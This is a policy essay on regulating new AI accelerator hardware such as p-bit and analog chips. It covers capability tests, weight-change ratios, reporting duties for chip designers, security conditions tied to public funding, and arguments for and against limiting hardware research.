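The main objection to capability tests is that they can only be run once a model already works. A developer could give some warning by training small versions first and extrapolating from the results. Z1T's loss fell smoothly as its training compute grew, so this might work for p-bit models too, although skills such as hacking are harder to predict than loss. Testers would also need access to the actual hardware, because noise can make an analog copy of a model behave differently from the digital original.

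Chips that keep learning would need repeated tests. Kashif and colleagues propose a warning measure, the share of a chip's weights that have changed within a set period. A regulator could require new tests when that share exceeds some limit. Many neuromorphic chips can signal when their learning rule changes a weight, so an inspector could calculate the share without seeing the weights.

But the ratio measures only how many weights change, so it doesn't show how much the change matters. Fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour by training only a small set of added weights. Analog weights also drift without any learning, and that drift would not raise a flag. Tests would still be needed, though the ratio could prompt them.

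### Reporting duties and public money

The frontier-AI laws in the EU, California and New York place duties on model developers, not chip designers. A modest addition would require designers to report new kinds of accelerator. The duty could apply to any chip sold for AI that its manufacturer says can't be given a TPP rating. A company that argued its chips perform no multiply-accumulates would then have to report them, so it couldn't use that argument to avoid oversight. The report could cover the chip's design, the number sold, the buyers and the largest model anyone had trained on it.

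The quantum export controls offer a precedent for requiring reports before licences. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that requiring licences for staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to the field, since more than half of American degrees in quantum-related subjects go to temporary residents. It instead issued a general licence that lets employers share the technology but makes them report each year on who has access. The bureau can still require an individual licence if it sees a problem.

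Filing a yearly report would cost a start-up much less than complying with a licensing system. The reports would give officials the performance data they need to choose a limit, and a list of the companies it would affect, though officials might collect the reports and do nothing with them. The reports would provide no information about chips that Chinese companies made and used in China.

Governments have more influence over companies they fund. The Commerce Department's final agreement with Extropic could require a secret key on the p-bit chip itself, a protected usage meter and a record of sales. The Z1's design is already fixed, but the funding would also help pay for the Z1.5, so these requirements could still be included in that chip's design. Changing a design before tape-out is much cheaper than replacing chips after sale.

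The CHIPS Act of 2022 already imposes conditions of this kind. Companies that take its factory subsidies must accept limits on expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Extropic might object that privately funded competitors would avoid the extra work. Public funders could reduce that disadvantage by paying for a security circuit that any designer could use. Britain's ARIA could apply the same condition to companies that use its testing laboratory. These conditions would not bind a company that needed no public help.

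### Limits on hardware research

The most restrictive option is to limit the research itself. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. A similar agreement could also cover hardware that made large training runs cheaper or harder to detect.

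Such a clause would be difficult to word. A ban on research into more efficient AI hardware would cover the next GPU as well as the next p-bit chip. A narrower ban on p-bits would affect work that has little to do with AI, such as the Santa Barbara team's machine, which was tested on a physics problem. Negotiators could borrow the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of basic scientific research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge rather than for a practical purpose. The Santa Barbara experiment might qualify as basic research and Extropic's Z1 would not, but the company could still use whatever the university published.

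Supporters of early limits can argue that control is easiest while few groups understand a technology. Nobody can withdraw a design once it is published, and if a 28-nanometre factory can make the chip, many countries could produce it. Regulators who wait for proof that the chips can train frontier models might miss the best time to act.

The case against a research ban is stronger at present. No analog or p-bit system has trained a model near a legal threshold, while the possible benefits, especially lower energy use, extend well beyond frontier AI. A ban would also be very hard to enforce, because researchers can study p-bits on FPGAs or ordinary GPUs without a large data centre. Nguyen argues that when a field still consists mainly of people and prototypes, export controls mostly restrict the exchange of knowledge. A research ban would restrict it even more, and might push scientists towards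 countries that had not signed up to the ban. It would also discourage the companies best placed to add monitoring features from working with regulators.

A government that wanted to act early could leave laboratory research unregulated and require notice before anyone builds a cluster above a set size. Extropic's plan for a billion p-bits in 2027 would be an obvious first case.
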